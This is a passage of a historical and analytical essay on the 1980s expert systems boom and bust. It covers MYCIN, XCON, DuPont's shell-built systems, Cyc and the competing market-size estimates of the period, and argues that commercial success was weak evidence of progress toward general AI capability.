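# What the expert systems boom and bust of the 1980s implies for reading commercial AI success as progress

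## What were expert systems, and why does their history matter for judging AI progress?

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to problems in one narrow field, such as choosing an antibiotic for a blood infection. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, many of them at Stanford University. In the 1980s expert systems became a business. Start-ups sold the software, large firms set up AI groups, and governments in the United States, Europe and Japan paid for big research programmes. By the early 1990s most of that business had disappeared, and funding for AI research had shrunk.

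The name "expert system" was more modest than it may sound. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explained in *Expert Systems* that "expert" meant narrow specialization as well as competence, and that systems often succeeded because of this narrow focus.

### How the programs worked

An expert system has two main parts, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by the builders of the medical program MYCIN. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules about the subject. The inference engine is general-purpose code that applies those rules to a case. Because the two are separate, someone can add or correct a rule without rewriting the engine. This is usually the job of a knowledge engineer, who interviews a specialist, turns the answers into rules, runs them on test cases and goes back to the specialist with the mistakes.

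One of MYCIN's real rules appears in *Knowledge Based Systems*. If the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that the organism is bacteroides. The 0.7 is a weight for the strength of the evidence. Simpler rules can do without weights, and four made-up ones for a car that will not start are enough to show the mechanism:

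1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, then replace it.
3. If the battery is flat and five years old or less, then recharge it.
4. If the engine turns over and the fuel gauge reads empty, then fill the tank.

Suppose the owner types in three facts: the engine does not turn over, the headlights are dim, and the battery is seven years old. The inference engine compares these facts with the if-parts of the rules. Rule 1 matches, so the inference engine adds a new fact, that the battery is flat. Rule 2 now matches, and the program recommends a new battery. This method is called forward chaining, in which the program reasons from the data to whatever conclusions follow.

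MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and looks for data that would support it. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarizes how the program establishes a goal. The program first checks whether the goal is already a known fact. If not, it finds a rule that concludes the goal and tries to establish each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If no rule concludes the goal, it asks the user.

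With the car, the program might begin with the goal "replace the battery" and no facts. Rule 2 concludes that goal, but only if the battery is flat, so the program turns to Rule 1, which concludes that the battery is flat. No rule determines whether the engine turns over, so the program asks the owner, then asks about the headlights and the battery's age. The answers establish the goal. The program then tries the other two repairs. It rules out recharging because of the battery's age. It rules out filling the tank as soon as it finds that the engine does not turn over, so it never asks about fuel. Skipping unnecessary questions made backward chaining well suited to consultations, where each question takes up a busy person's time.

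If a car's engine turns over and its tank is half full, but damp in the ignition keeps it from starting, none of the four rules matches and the program reaches no conclusion. This failure is fairly harmless, since the owner at least knows to look elsewhere. A corroded cable clamp is worse because it can keep the engine from turning and dim the headlights, just as a flat battery does. The program then recommends a new battery, as before, and gives no sign that anything is unusual. Because the rules contain nothing about cables, the program cannot detect that it has left them out.

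John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used the word "brittle" for this weakness in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). His example was MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead of cholera long before then. He granted that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea too, and he thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense.

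Repairing a gap in an expert system's rules took a specialist's time. *Knowledge Based Systems* reproduces a session in which a clinician objects that MYCIN has named one bacterium wrongly and missed two others. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, takes the clinician back through the rules that produced the answer, and the clinician confirms that each is correct. The problem is a missing rule, and TEIRESIAS ends by prompting the clinician to write it.

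### Why researchers gave up generality

Three research systems did most to establish the approach. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in 1965, proposed structures for unknown organic compounds from the output of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and sorts the fragments by mass. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, asked physicians questions about patients with blood infections or meningitis and recommended antibiotics. PROSPECTOR (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) helped geologists judge possible drilling sites. SRI, the institute that developed it, credits it with predicting an unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State.

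All three went against the field's earlier ambition. In AI's first decade, many researchers hoped to find methods of reasoning that would work on any problem, and one well-known program was named the General Problem Solver. But a general program has to search through possible sequences of actions, and there are so many that a computer runs out of time and memory long before it reaches a sensible decision. Researchers also found that even telling the verbs from the nouns in a sentence took a vast amount of background knowledge, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM.

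DENDRAL offered a way round both problems by taking on one task and loading the program with what specialists knew about it. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Edward Feigenbaum, one of the project's leaders, argued that a program's problem-solving power came mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He considered general problem-solvers "too weak" to build on. He thought people also depended on specialist knowledge, and that a chess master was unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. This view marked a change of mind within the profession. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 the standard question about DENDRAL was what all this good chemistry had to do with AI. Ten years later he could quote colleagues who described the move towards knowledge as a paradigm shift.

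Looking back in *DENDRAL* on the project they had worked on, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) wrote that a useful system became possible "by lowering one's sights" from broad problems to a particular one. They added that DENDRAL's success, at a time when the search for general systems was failing, attracted attention but did not settle which approach was better.

The programs that went on to make money came from a deliberate move away from generality. That is evidence against reading their sales as progress towards general intelligence, though not conclusive evidence. If knowledge is the main source of intelligence, as Feigenbaum's group believed, each narrow success might still be a step towards something broader, but only if people could collect the knowledge cheaply and make the pieces work together.

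### MYCIN without the medicine

*Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes an early test of whether the method could work outside medicine. In the autumn of 1974, Bill van Melle, who worked with the MYCIN team, replaced the system's medical rules with fifteen rules about a car's horn circuit, using a 1975 Pontiac service manual. One rule says, roughly, that if the horn is dead, the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, and a test lamp stays dark at a certain terminal, then the relay needs replacing. The engine handled the new rules, but the test also showed that a few parts of the code, which was supposed to work for any subject, were still specific to medicine. For example, the code sometimes used the word "organism" to mean "cause".

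The team developed the emptied program into a tool named EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN". It was an early shell, which is reusable reasoning software that a customer fills with rules. Feigenbaum reported that his group used a version of MYCIN without its infection rules to build PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests. The engineers drew 55 rules from one lung specialist and 100 cases, then tested the program on 150 more cases. It agreed with the specialist about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and under 20 person-weeks of engineering.

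The EMYCIN manual contains a less flattering example, intended only to teach readers how to use the tool. It is a business adviser whose only rule is that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees needs a large computer. Given IBM, a payroll problem and ten million employees, the program recommends a large computer. Given Stanford and an inventory problem, it reports that it cannot reach a conclusion, because nobody has entered a rule about inventory.

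Developers could reuse the same inference engine for problems with infections, lungs and car horns, which saved work, but they had to gather new expertise for each subject. In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the current one in large language models, Senator (2026) identifies gathering that expertise as the major cost of building a system.

### The boom and bust in outline

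An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after a boom. Writers disagree about whether one occurred in the 1970s. Senator dates a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980, while *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, rejects the idea, partly because membership of a leading AI society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Nobody disputes that a winter followed the events below. The entries for 1980, 1985 and 1989 follow Senator, and those for 1983, 1984 and 1987 follow *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

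| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | The first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence includes eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in the title. |
| 1983 | Amid fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the US defence research agency DARPA launches its Strategic Computing Initiative. |
| 1984 | At the association's annual meeting Drew McDermott of Yale warns that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter". |
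| 1985 | Investment runs at around $1 billion a year, by typical estimates. |
| 1987 | DARPA abandons its self-driving land vehicle, the flagship of the initiative. |
| 1989 | A new annual conference opens for AI applications already in use. |
| 1990–1993 | Discussion of expert systems drops steeply as the industry fades. |

When the winter ended depends on what one counts. A common dating is 1987 to 1993. Senator extends it to the mid-1990s, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a slump of two decades, with references to artificial intelligence in books still declining in 2010. Yet in 1991, during the winter, the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover.

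### What a boom can be evidence of

When a technology called AI makes money and becomes widely used, how much evidence is that of general capability, meaning the range and difficulty of tasks a system can do without being rebuilt for each one?

There are decent reasons to treat commercial success as some evidence of progress. Laboratory demonstrations had misled people before. SHRDLU, a celebrated 1971 program, answered questions in English about a table of toy blocks, and its dialogue impressed a generation of students. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with the blocks. Customers bring problems that no researcher has scripted. In his *Foreword* to the MYCIN team's 1984 book, Allen Newell considered working at human scale, and not on a toy task, part of the meaning of "expert system".

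Customers pay to have a problem solved, and the solution need not be intelligent in any general way. Like expert systems, relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables, came out of research laboratories and university start-ups, and they reached the market at about the same time. They did far better commercially, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses by selling them. Its revenue did not show how close anyone was to building a thinking machine.

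Much of the confusion comes from treating usefulness, revenue, investment and general capability as the same thing. They often rise together in a boom, but one can also rise without the others.

Skill does not guarantee usefulness, the benefit a system brings to its users. McCarthy reported that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease, but that nobody had put it into regular service. Some of the experts he consulted wanted a way to keep its knowledge up to date. Others thought it was far from usable because it could not detect when a case exceeded its limits. Senator adds that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so even a perfect diagnostic program might save little time.

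Revenue counts only what customers pay a seller, so it misses the value of programs that firms build for themselves. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to configure its computers, and the program could save the company money without anybody buying a copy. Revenue can also overstate usefulness, because the sale of a shell counts in full even if the buyer never manages to fill it with rules that work. It was also hard to decide which sales to include. Newell complained that people were already applying the label "expert system" to almost any program with a practical use, a vague link to AI and some pretension to success, because the label had become an advantage.

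Investment mostly reflects what people believe about the future, since they commit money in the hope of a later return. The Strategic Computing Initiative was based on the assumption that existing methods were ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. One organization's investment can also become another's revenue. When a corporation set up an AI group and bought software for it, the vendor recorded a sale before anyone knew whether the corporation's investment was a good one.

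General capability is the hardest of the four to see in financial accounts. A thousand expert systems in a thousand fields could bring in a great deal of money while each remained as narrow as MYCIN. A steady fall in the labour needed to enter each new field would have been a better sign. PUFF, for example, took 50 hours of a specialist's time. That one figure proves little, and PUFF's subject, breathing tests, may have been an easy case, but a series of such figures across increasingly hard subjects would have been better evidence of generality than the industry's total sales.

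## How did the best-known expert system make money, and did that show general ability?

XCON was an expert system that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. The people who built and maintained it left a long record of what it took to write, correct and extend it. For several years, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it was the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could look at to judge what the technology was worth.

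John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on the program in December 1978. He called it R1, and Digital called it XCON. Drew McDermott of Yale, who warned of an AI winter, is a different person.

### How an order went through the program

Most manufacturers offered a few standard models, but Digital let customers put together a VAX computer from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Digital's technical editors had to check by hand that each order included every necessary part, then work out where each part went, which took a long time. The company had already tried and failed three times to automate the job with conventional programs. Bobrow and colleagues thought these attempts failed at least partly because programmers found it hard to see how the pieces of such a program interacted, or to change them as they learned more.

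The job required a lot of detailed knowledge. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) explains that Digital supported about 420 components for the first VAX model, and that a configurer needed about eight facts on each, such as its voltage. The configurer also had to know how the parts could fit together. For example, circuit boards sat in racks called backplanes, which came in two sizes. One large backplane could usually replace two small ones. It could not replace the second and third in a box, because that space straddled two power regulators and all the boards in a backplane had to draw on the same one.

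Rules suited this job well. The specialists already thought of it as a series of subtasks, each with a usual action and a list of exceptions. And if the program made its decisions in the right order, it rarely had to go back and undo one, so it avoided most of the searching that had defeated general problem-solvers. XCON worked forward from the order, in six stages:

1. It looked for serious faults, such as parts that needed different voltages, and added missing parts. Every seven "slave" tape drives, for instance, needed a master drive.
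2. It filled the cabinets that held the central processor.
3. It placed boxes in the expansion cabinets and circuit boards in the boxes.
4. It assigned connection panels to the cabinets.
5. It laid out the cabinets and free-standing devices on the floor.
6. It chose the cables.

The rules for power supplies show how a single step worked. If a module in a cabinet needed a power supply and one was available, a general rule put it in place. If none was available, another rule added one to the order. One kind of module also needed a particular regulator, so it had its own rule, which the program applied when both that rule and the general one matched. When no more rules matched, the program went on to the next subtask.

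On average, each of 20 sample orders had 88 components and took the program about 1,050 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computer time. The program then printed diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Only the circuit boards required much trial and error, because fitting them into limited space is a packing problem. If the boards did not fit in the best sequence, the program tried worse ones, and if those failed, it added another box to the order.

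### Where the savings came from

Digital's customers paid once their machines were working, so a missing part delayed payment. XCON made configuration faster and more accurate. It also made configurations more uniform, which helped Digital tune its factory. Bobrow and colleagues reported that by 1986 XCON was configuring over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders.

Time put the savings at $25 million a year. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Digital's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Digital had a commercial interest in AI. It had been the main supplier of computers to AI laboratories in the 1970s, and it was building up its own AI business when XCON gave it a reputation as a leader in the field.

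Even if both figures are accurate, the savings depended as much on Digital's business as on its software. A manufacturer that sold only standard models would have saved almost nothing with an equally good program. If Digital had sold twice as many VAX computers, its savings might have doubled with no change to XCON's rules. The gap between $25 million and $40 million is not evidence that XCON became more capable, and the larger figure also includes savings from a second program.

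### Getting the rules out of the specialists

McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics of the job, studied two manuals, and wrote a prototype that could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it had only about a third. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalled being surprised that the program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

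The specialists could describe the subtasks clearly, but they were poor at listing exceptions on demand. When McDermott pressed them for anything he had missed, they typically assured him that he had it all. When they then saw the program's output, they would "look at me strangely", McDermott wrote, and ask how the program could have done that. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once they had explained it. He suspected that people store this kind of knowledge in a way that makes it very hard to recall the conditions for an action from the action alone.

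This difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition problem. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, called it the critical problem in building an expert system. He instead favoured having a program infer rules from examples of a specialist's decisions.

### A good test followed by a bad year

In October and November 1979, six specialists checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and judged the program good enough to use in place of human experts. Over the next few months it configured more than 300 further orders, and only nine of the results were unacceptable.

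The rest of 1980 went much worse. Between May and December, as more plants began to use the program, the staff who supervised it filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. People at Digital had expected it to get at least 90 percent right before long. The reports fell into five groups of roughly equal size, and two of these, data-entry mistakes and misunderstandings by the person reporting, were not the program's fault. The other three covered nearly one order in four, each with a suspected error or gap in the program's knowledge. McDermott concluded that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Orders had also become more complex by June, which probably added to the problems.

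One failure arose because XCON's builders did not know how the factory handled incomplete orders. About a fifth of orders arrived with parts missing, and XCON added those parts, as designed. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made the program less useful. The plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so technicians could not follow a diagram that included parts nobody had bought. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital fixed the problem by adding about 50 rules, which made XCON configure such orders a second time without the items whose required parts were missing.

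The floor plans had a similar weakness, although McDermott knew about that one. The early program had no information about the customer's room, so it put everything in a straight line, as if the room were endlessly long. A technical editor would have known to allow for walls. The plan looked finished, but some cable lengths could be wrong.

These failures are examples of brittleness. XCON chose most of its steps by matching rules and did not check whether the result made sense, so people had to find the errors in its diagrams.

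### Upkeep grew with the rules

In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after XCON. Most of them were engineers with no AI expertise, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it on their own. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

That cost continued after the early errors were fixed, because Digital kept bringing out new products. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had reached 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

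| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The first release had 772 rules. Histories often cite 480, which counts only the rules about configuration. The rest did jobs such as counting parts and printing the results.

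Rule counts are a poor guide to ability. The 1980 rewrite added some capabilities but removed about a third of the rules, mostly because McDermott's team found duplicates and unnecessary steps. Bobrow and colleagues estimated that about half of the roughly 2,500 rules Digital later added refined what the program already did, 35 percent handled new types of computer, and 15 percent extended the task, for example to floor layout.

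By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining XCON and its other internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. That is a large staff, even for several systems, when the software was meant to reduce a company's dependence on scarce experts.

### What carried over to the next problem

If XCON had been a step towards general ability, extending it to a second subject should have taken much less work than the first. The PDP-11, an older family of computers that Digital also sold, provided an early test. McDermott considered configuring them essentially the same task in the abstract, but the PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints on them were less clear-cut. He thought that if his team had started there, Digital would probably never have adopted the program. XCON did eventually configure PDP-11s, but the rules for new types of computer numbered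 nearly 900 (35 percent of 2,500), more than in the entire first release.

The next program, XSEL, helped salespeople choose components to suit a customer and passed the order to XCON. Although the two tasks were closely related, Carnegie Mellon again did the early development, and Digital again had to train people to maintain the system because XCON's staff had no time for a second one. Polit reported that Digital then set up a formal training programme, a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

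The programming language was reusable, and so were the habits of interviewing specialists and testing rules on real orders. In October 1980 two members of Digital's group extended XCON to a second VAX model, which required much of the same knowledge as the first. Polit thought the main achievement was that an industrial company had learned to run an AI system. But Digital's staff had done most of that learning, and XCON itself was no better prepared for a new subject in 1987 than in 1980.

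### DuPont's many small systems

The chemical company DuPont avoided large systems like XCON and encouraged its employees to build small ones. Rounds described the scheme in *Small Tailored Expert Systems for Private Companies*, drawing on an April 1987 interview with Ed Mahler, who ran it. Employees who already used personal computers took a two-day course on a commercial shell, then wrote rules for problems of their own. By the time of the interview, DuPont had trained about 800 people, and they had written hundreds of simple programs. *Time* reported that 200 systems were in use and that Mahler expected 2,000 by 1990.

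Mahler put the annual return at about 700 percent. The figure was that high partly because he counted only training as an investment, since DuPont's managers already had computers and the company held a site licence for the software. He may not have counted the hours that employees spent writing rules. Still, the programs were cheap. A DuPont executive said that a typical one took a person-month to build and saved $100,000 a year.

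PUFF, the breathing-test program, had needed up to 20 person-weeks of engineering, while DuPont's employees were finishing a system in about four. This drop may not show growing generality, because the problems had become smaller too. Rounds was writing about systems of perhaps 100 to 500 rules, and he expected many of the programs from such schemes to be of little value. DuPont also reduced the need for interviews by having the specialist write the rules, which works best when the problem is simple enough for a beginner to program.

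Rounds aptly compared shells to spreadsheets. A spreadsheet program is general in that people can use it for almost any calculation, but each user has to supply the formulas. A company that goes from 200 spreadsheets to 2,000 has found more uses for the software, but the software has not changed. DuPont's adoption figures could have risen tenfold in the same way, without any system being able to do more than its predecessors.

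### The savings were still real

Digital's savings could still have been real. Even if each of its 59 maintenance staff cost $150,000 a year, a generous guess for the time, the total would be under $9 million, well below the savings that Digital claimed. Bobrow and colleagues judged that XCON's upkeep was expensive but well worth the money. XCON also worked where three conventional programs had failed. McDermott got it ready for use in less than a person-year, and he doubted that anyone could have built it nearly as quickly with traditional tools.

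XCON was progress in programming, because rules gave people a practical way to write software for jobs full of exceptions and to correct it one exception at a time. People who looked at XCON in the mid-1980s were right to conclude that AI research had produced a valuable technique.

The savings are much weaker evidence about how capable the programs were. IBM's first expert system, DEFT, diagnosed faults in large disk drives during final testing. Time reported that it initially cost roughly $100,000 and saved $12 million a year, almost half of what the magazine credited to XCON, which had taken over 50 person-years to develop. DEFT probably saved that much because IBM had found an expensive bottleneck that a modest program could relieve.

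XSEL passed its orders to XCON, but the two programs worked together because people had designed them for two steps of the same business process. Neither had the common knowledge needed to handle an unfamiliar subject. Their cooperation therefore does little to support the idea that enough narrow programs, covering enough subjects, might add up to a system that was no longer narrow. Some researchers were trying to build programs that reasoned from general principles, but in 1986 Bobrow and colleagues described these as too slow for large practical problems and useful only for research.

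### Cyc and the attempt to write down common knowledge

Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, set out to supply that common knowledge directly. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), was meant to hold the everyday knowledge that people bring to every subject, rather than the rules of one speciality, as an expert system did. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of this knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. He believed the program could then use it to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

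If the plan had worked, it would have solved the knowledge acquisition problem, because people would have done the bulk of the hand-coding once and each new subject would then have taken little work. The plan was also a serious test of the idea, held by Feigenbaum's group, that intelligence comes mainly from knowledge.

Lenat had far more resources than the builders of any ordinary expert system. Communications of the ACM reports that, starting in 1983, he had 400 researchers and more than $500 million from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industrial consortium formed to counter Japanese competition. Those figures may describe the whole consortium, since 400 people working only on Cyc would have used up Lenat's 2,000 person-years in five years.

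Cyc did not become the general learner that Lenat had planned, partly because its developers found it impossible to build a single consistent knowledge base. One failed project cannot prove that no amount of hand-coded knowledge would be enough, and Lenat's estimate may have been too low. But in 1994, as the consortium began to break up, Cyc moved to a private company that continued to develop and license it. The knowledge base has since grown to 30 million rules, nearly 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987, and these have still not produced the self-taught system they were written to create.

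## How big was the boom, and what did its revenue figures count?

Vendors' revenue does not include what Digital saved with XCON or what DuPont saved with its many small programs. Most estimates of the boom's size cover only the companies that sold AI products and services. A widely repeated estimate, from the passage *AI becomes an industry (1980–present)* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, is that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions of dollars in 1988.

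That total covers much more than expert systems. Russell and Norvig counted hundreds of companies, including makers of robots, vision systems and specialized hardware. We can break down the total using figures from the time, but those figures are rough. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on 1980s AI start-ups, Phillips (1999) found that even reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

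### What the tool vendors earned

Paul Harmon, who edited the newsletter Expert Systems Strategies, made yearly estimates of what American vendors earned from shells and other tools for building expert systems. In *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) he put their income, including consulting, at about $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989. His table gives these amounts in millions of dollars:

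| Source of income | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools, mostly $5,000 to $8,000 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Tools for mainframes (large central computers) | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Tools written in Lisp, the main language of AI research | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Tools for one type of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| All tools | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |
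| Consulting, at 30 percent of tool income | 20.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
| Total as printed | 87.8 | 104.7 | 131.1 |

Harmon called his method "less than scientific". He asked vendors about their sales, customers and staff, talked to companies that used the tools, made discreet phone calls, and adjusted the data until they were more or less consistent. Because he had promised his sources anonymity, he published few figures for individual companies. Many vendors were reluctant to help that year, partly because several had done worse in 1989 than they expected. Harmon trusted the overall picture, though he did not think any single number was correct.

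The table also contains mistakes. The 1990 figures for tools and consulting add up to $141.1 million, $10 million more than the printed total. For mid-sized tools, Harmon's text gives $23.5 million for 1988 and about $30 million for 1989, but the table lists those figures under 1989 and 1990, so they may be in the wrong columns. Harmon also writes that consulting typically added 35 to 40 percent to a vendor's tool income, while the table uses 30 percent. With the text's figures, the 1989 total would be roughly $117 million to $122 million.

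None of this changes the scale of around $100 million a year, but income is a poor guide even to how many tools people were buying. Income from mainframe tools doubled from 1988 to 1989, although the number of copies sold rose only from about 175 to 237. Average income per copy rose from about $63,000 to $93,000. Sales of the most popular small tool, VP-Expert, also doubled in 1989, but it cost $249 or less, and total income from small tools fell by about 40 percent.

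Ovum, a London research firm, published figures about twice as high as Harmon's. Harmon suspected that Ovum had not allowed for discounts, or for site licences, which let a company use many copies under one agreement. His suspicion is plausible because Ovum's own analysts, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, had concluded in *Expert Systems—The Second Wave* (1988) that ordinary big companies would not buy several copies of a single-user tool at $50,000 each. But Harmon was guessing at a rival's method, and his own data were incomplete. The gap between the two sets of figures is much larger than a year's growth in Harmon's table, so taking one year's figure from Ovum and the next from Harmon could make a growing market appear to shrink by almost half.

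### Consulting and custom work

Harmon used a flat 30 percent for consulting, but the share varied widely between firms. Teknowledge, one of the best-known start-ups, earned all its revenue in fiscal 1984 from custom systems, education and training, according to *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a forecast by the Californian market-research firm INPUT. Phillips reports that custom applications made up 90 percent of revenue at Carnegie Group, another start-up, in 1986 and still 70 percent in 1990. Harmon also left out the expert-systems work of conventional software houses, which he assumed was worth more than $20 million a year.

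INPUT expected customers to spend $115 million on AI software and services in 1985, including $68 million on professional services. Much of the custom work was for the US Defense Department. INPUT described a market dominated by government contractors, who were building command and control systems with traditional programming languages such as FORTRAN and Ada instead of expert-system tools. A large contract of this kind could raise the AI total even if no one bought an expert-system shell. Phillips adds that DARPA's research money alone made up a large part of the AI market.

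### The computers underneath

Many of the more expensive tools ran on a Lisp machine, a costly workstation built to run Lisp programs. Phillips puts the market for these machines at $200 million in 1986, with 58 percent going to the largest maker, Symbolics. That is more than double Harmon's estimate for all the tool vendors two years later. She also cites $85 million for 1985, but the two figures come from different publications, so part of the apparent jump may be a change in what people counted.

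The price of a Symbolics Lisp machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the company had to sell three and a half times as many to keep its revenue level. Resale also meant that one machine could produce revenue twice, first for its manufacturer and then for the company that resold it. In 1985, for example, Texas Instruments signed a three-year contract to sell $42 million of its Lisp machines to Sperry, another computer company, which wanted them for its own product line.

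Sales of ordinary computers are even harder to classify. Harmon reported that conventional manufacturers attributed significant hardware sales to expert systems, and that Sun, a workstation maker, claimed to get about 5 percent of its revenue from the AI market. Sun was by then selling well over $1 billion of computers a year, so that 5 percent would have been more than half of what Harmon's tool vendors earned from tools. But customers ran some expert systems on machines they already owned, and they could also use a new Sun workstation for other work.

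Some AI software companies' revenue also included hardware. IntelliCorp, which sold an expert-systems tool called KEE, increased its revenue by 255 percent in fiscal 1984, to $2.1 million. INPUT reports that management attributed the growth mainly to KEE licences and the BION workstation, a Sun computer loaded with genetic engineering software. The company then won a five-year, $5.6 million contract from the National Institutes of Health to run a shared computer service for geneticists. An investor who saw only the growth rate might not have realised how much of the company's business was in biology.

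### Money that never reached a vendor

Much of the $1 billion a year usually quoted for 1985 may have gone to companies' own AI staff. *Boom 1980–1987* (2024), a web history that gives no source for its version of the figure, attributes most of the spending to in-house departments. If the $1 billion estimate and INPUT's $115 million are both about right, little more than a tenth of the spending went to the software and services INPUT measured. The $1 billion estimate is much less reliable than INPUT's figure because it depends on what each company chose to call an AI department.

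Johnson and colleagues noted that internal programmes at electronics firms such as Siemens and Bull dominated the business in much of Europe, and that Olivetti preferred to give its products away to large customers. Such giveaways add nothing to software revenue, however much people use the products.

Users sometimes claimed very large savings. In *AI memories*, a former stock analyst recalls a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that the company's flight-pricing system was gaining it more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed he had misspoken, but others in the room took him seriously. If he was right, one airline gained about as much from one program as all of Harmon's vendors earned in 1989. Most claims were smaller and less specific. Johnson and colleagues found that banks rarely quoted an explicit financial return, though Security Pacific in California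 reported that a new fraud-detection system had prevented $144,000 of potential losses in one weekend.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In 1986, projections for the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion (the magazine Financial World) to $12 billion (the consulting firm Arthur D. Little). Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), a study of what became of the first commercial systems, reports that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth that size, which would also mean a few hundred million dollars.

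INPUT was much more cautious. It forecast that spending on AI software and services would grow from $65 million in 1984 to $480 million in 1988 and $885 million in 1990. Those totals aren't comparable with Harmon's, because they include custom development and programs that answer questions in ordinary English. The figures for tools are a closer match, although INPUT's also include programming languages. INPUT forecast $120 million for tools in 1988 and $170 million in 1989, about twice Harmon's estimates of $67.5 million and $80.5 million. If Ovum's figures were more accurate than Harmon's, INPUT's forecasts were roughly right.

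Not every forecaster was overoptimistic, and some of the largest misses may have come partly from broad definitions of AI. But definitions are unlikely to explain everything. Even the lowest 1986 projection that Phillips cites was five times her figure for actual revenue, and in 1988 Johnson and colleagues still predicted growth of over 30 percent a year. Harmon's table shows growth of 19 percent for the following year, or about 27 percent if the figures for mid-sized tools from his text are included.

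In another report, INPUT (1985) recalled Ada Lovelace's remark that people tend to overrate new developments in computing at first and then undervalue them. INPUT warned its clients that expert systems were certain to follow the same cycle, but it could not tell how far along they were.

### What each figure included

Much of the disagreement about the size of the boom disappears once the figures stand next to their definitions.

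| Source | Amount | What it included | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Billions in 1988 | Expert systems, robots, vision systems, specialized software and hardware | Not specified |
| INPUT | $115 million in 1985 | Expert systems, tools, AI languages, natural-language programs, custom work | Robots, vision, speech recognition, most hardware |
| *Boom 1980–1987* | Over $1 billion in 1985 | Corporate spending on AI, mostly in-house | Not specified |
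| Phillips | $200 million in 1986 | Lisp machines | Software, ordinary computers |
| Harmon | $105 million in 1989 | US vendors' income from tools, plus an allowance for their consulting | Hardware, languages, ready-made programs, software houses, in-house work |
| Ovum, as described by Harmon | About twice Harmon's figures | Vendors' income, perhaps without allowing for discounts and site licences | Not specified |

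Judging by the narrower figures, American sales of expert-system software, consulting and Lisp machines came to a few hundred million dollars a year at most. The total reaches billions only if it also includes robots and vision systems, ordinary computers, defence work or companies' internal budgets. The textbook figure may well be correct for everything called AI, but it is far too high for sales of expert systems.

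### How one project could count several times

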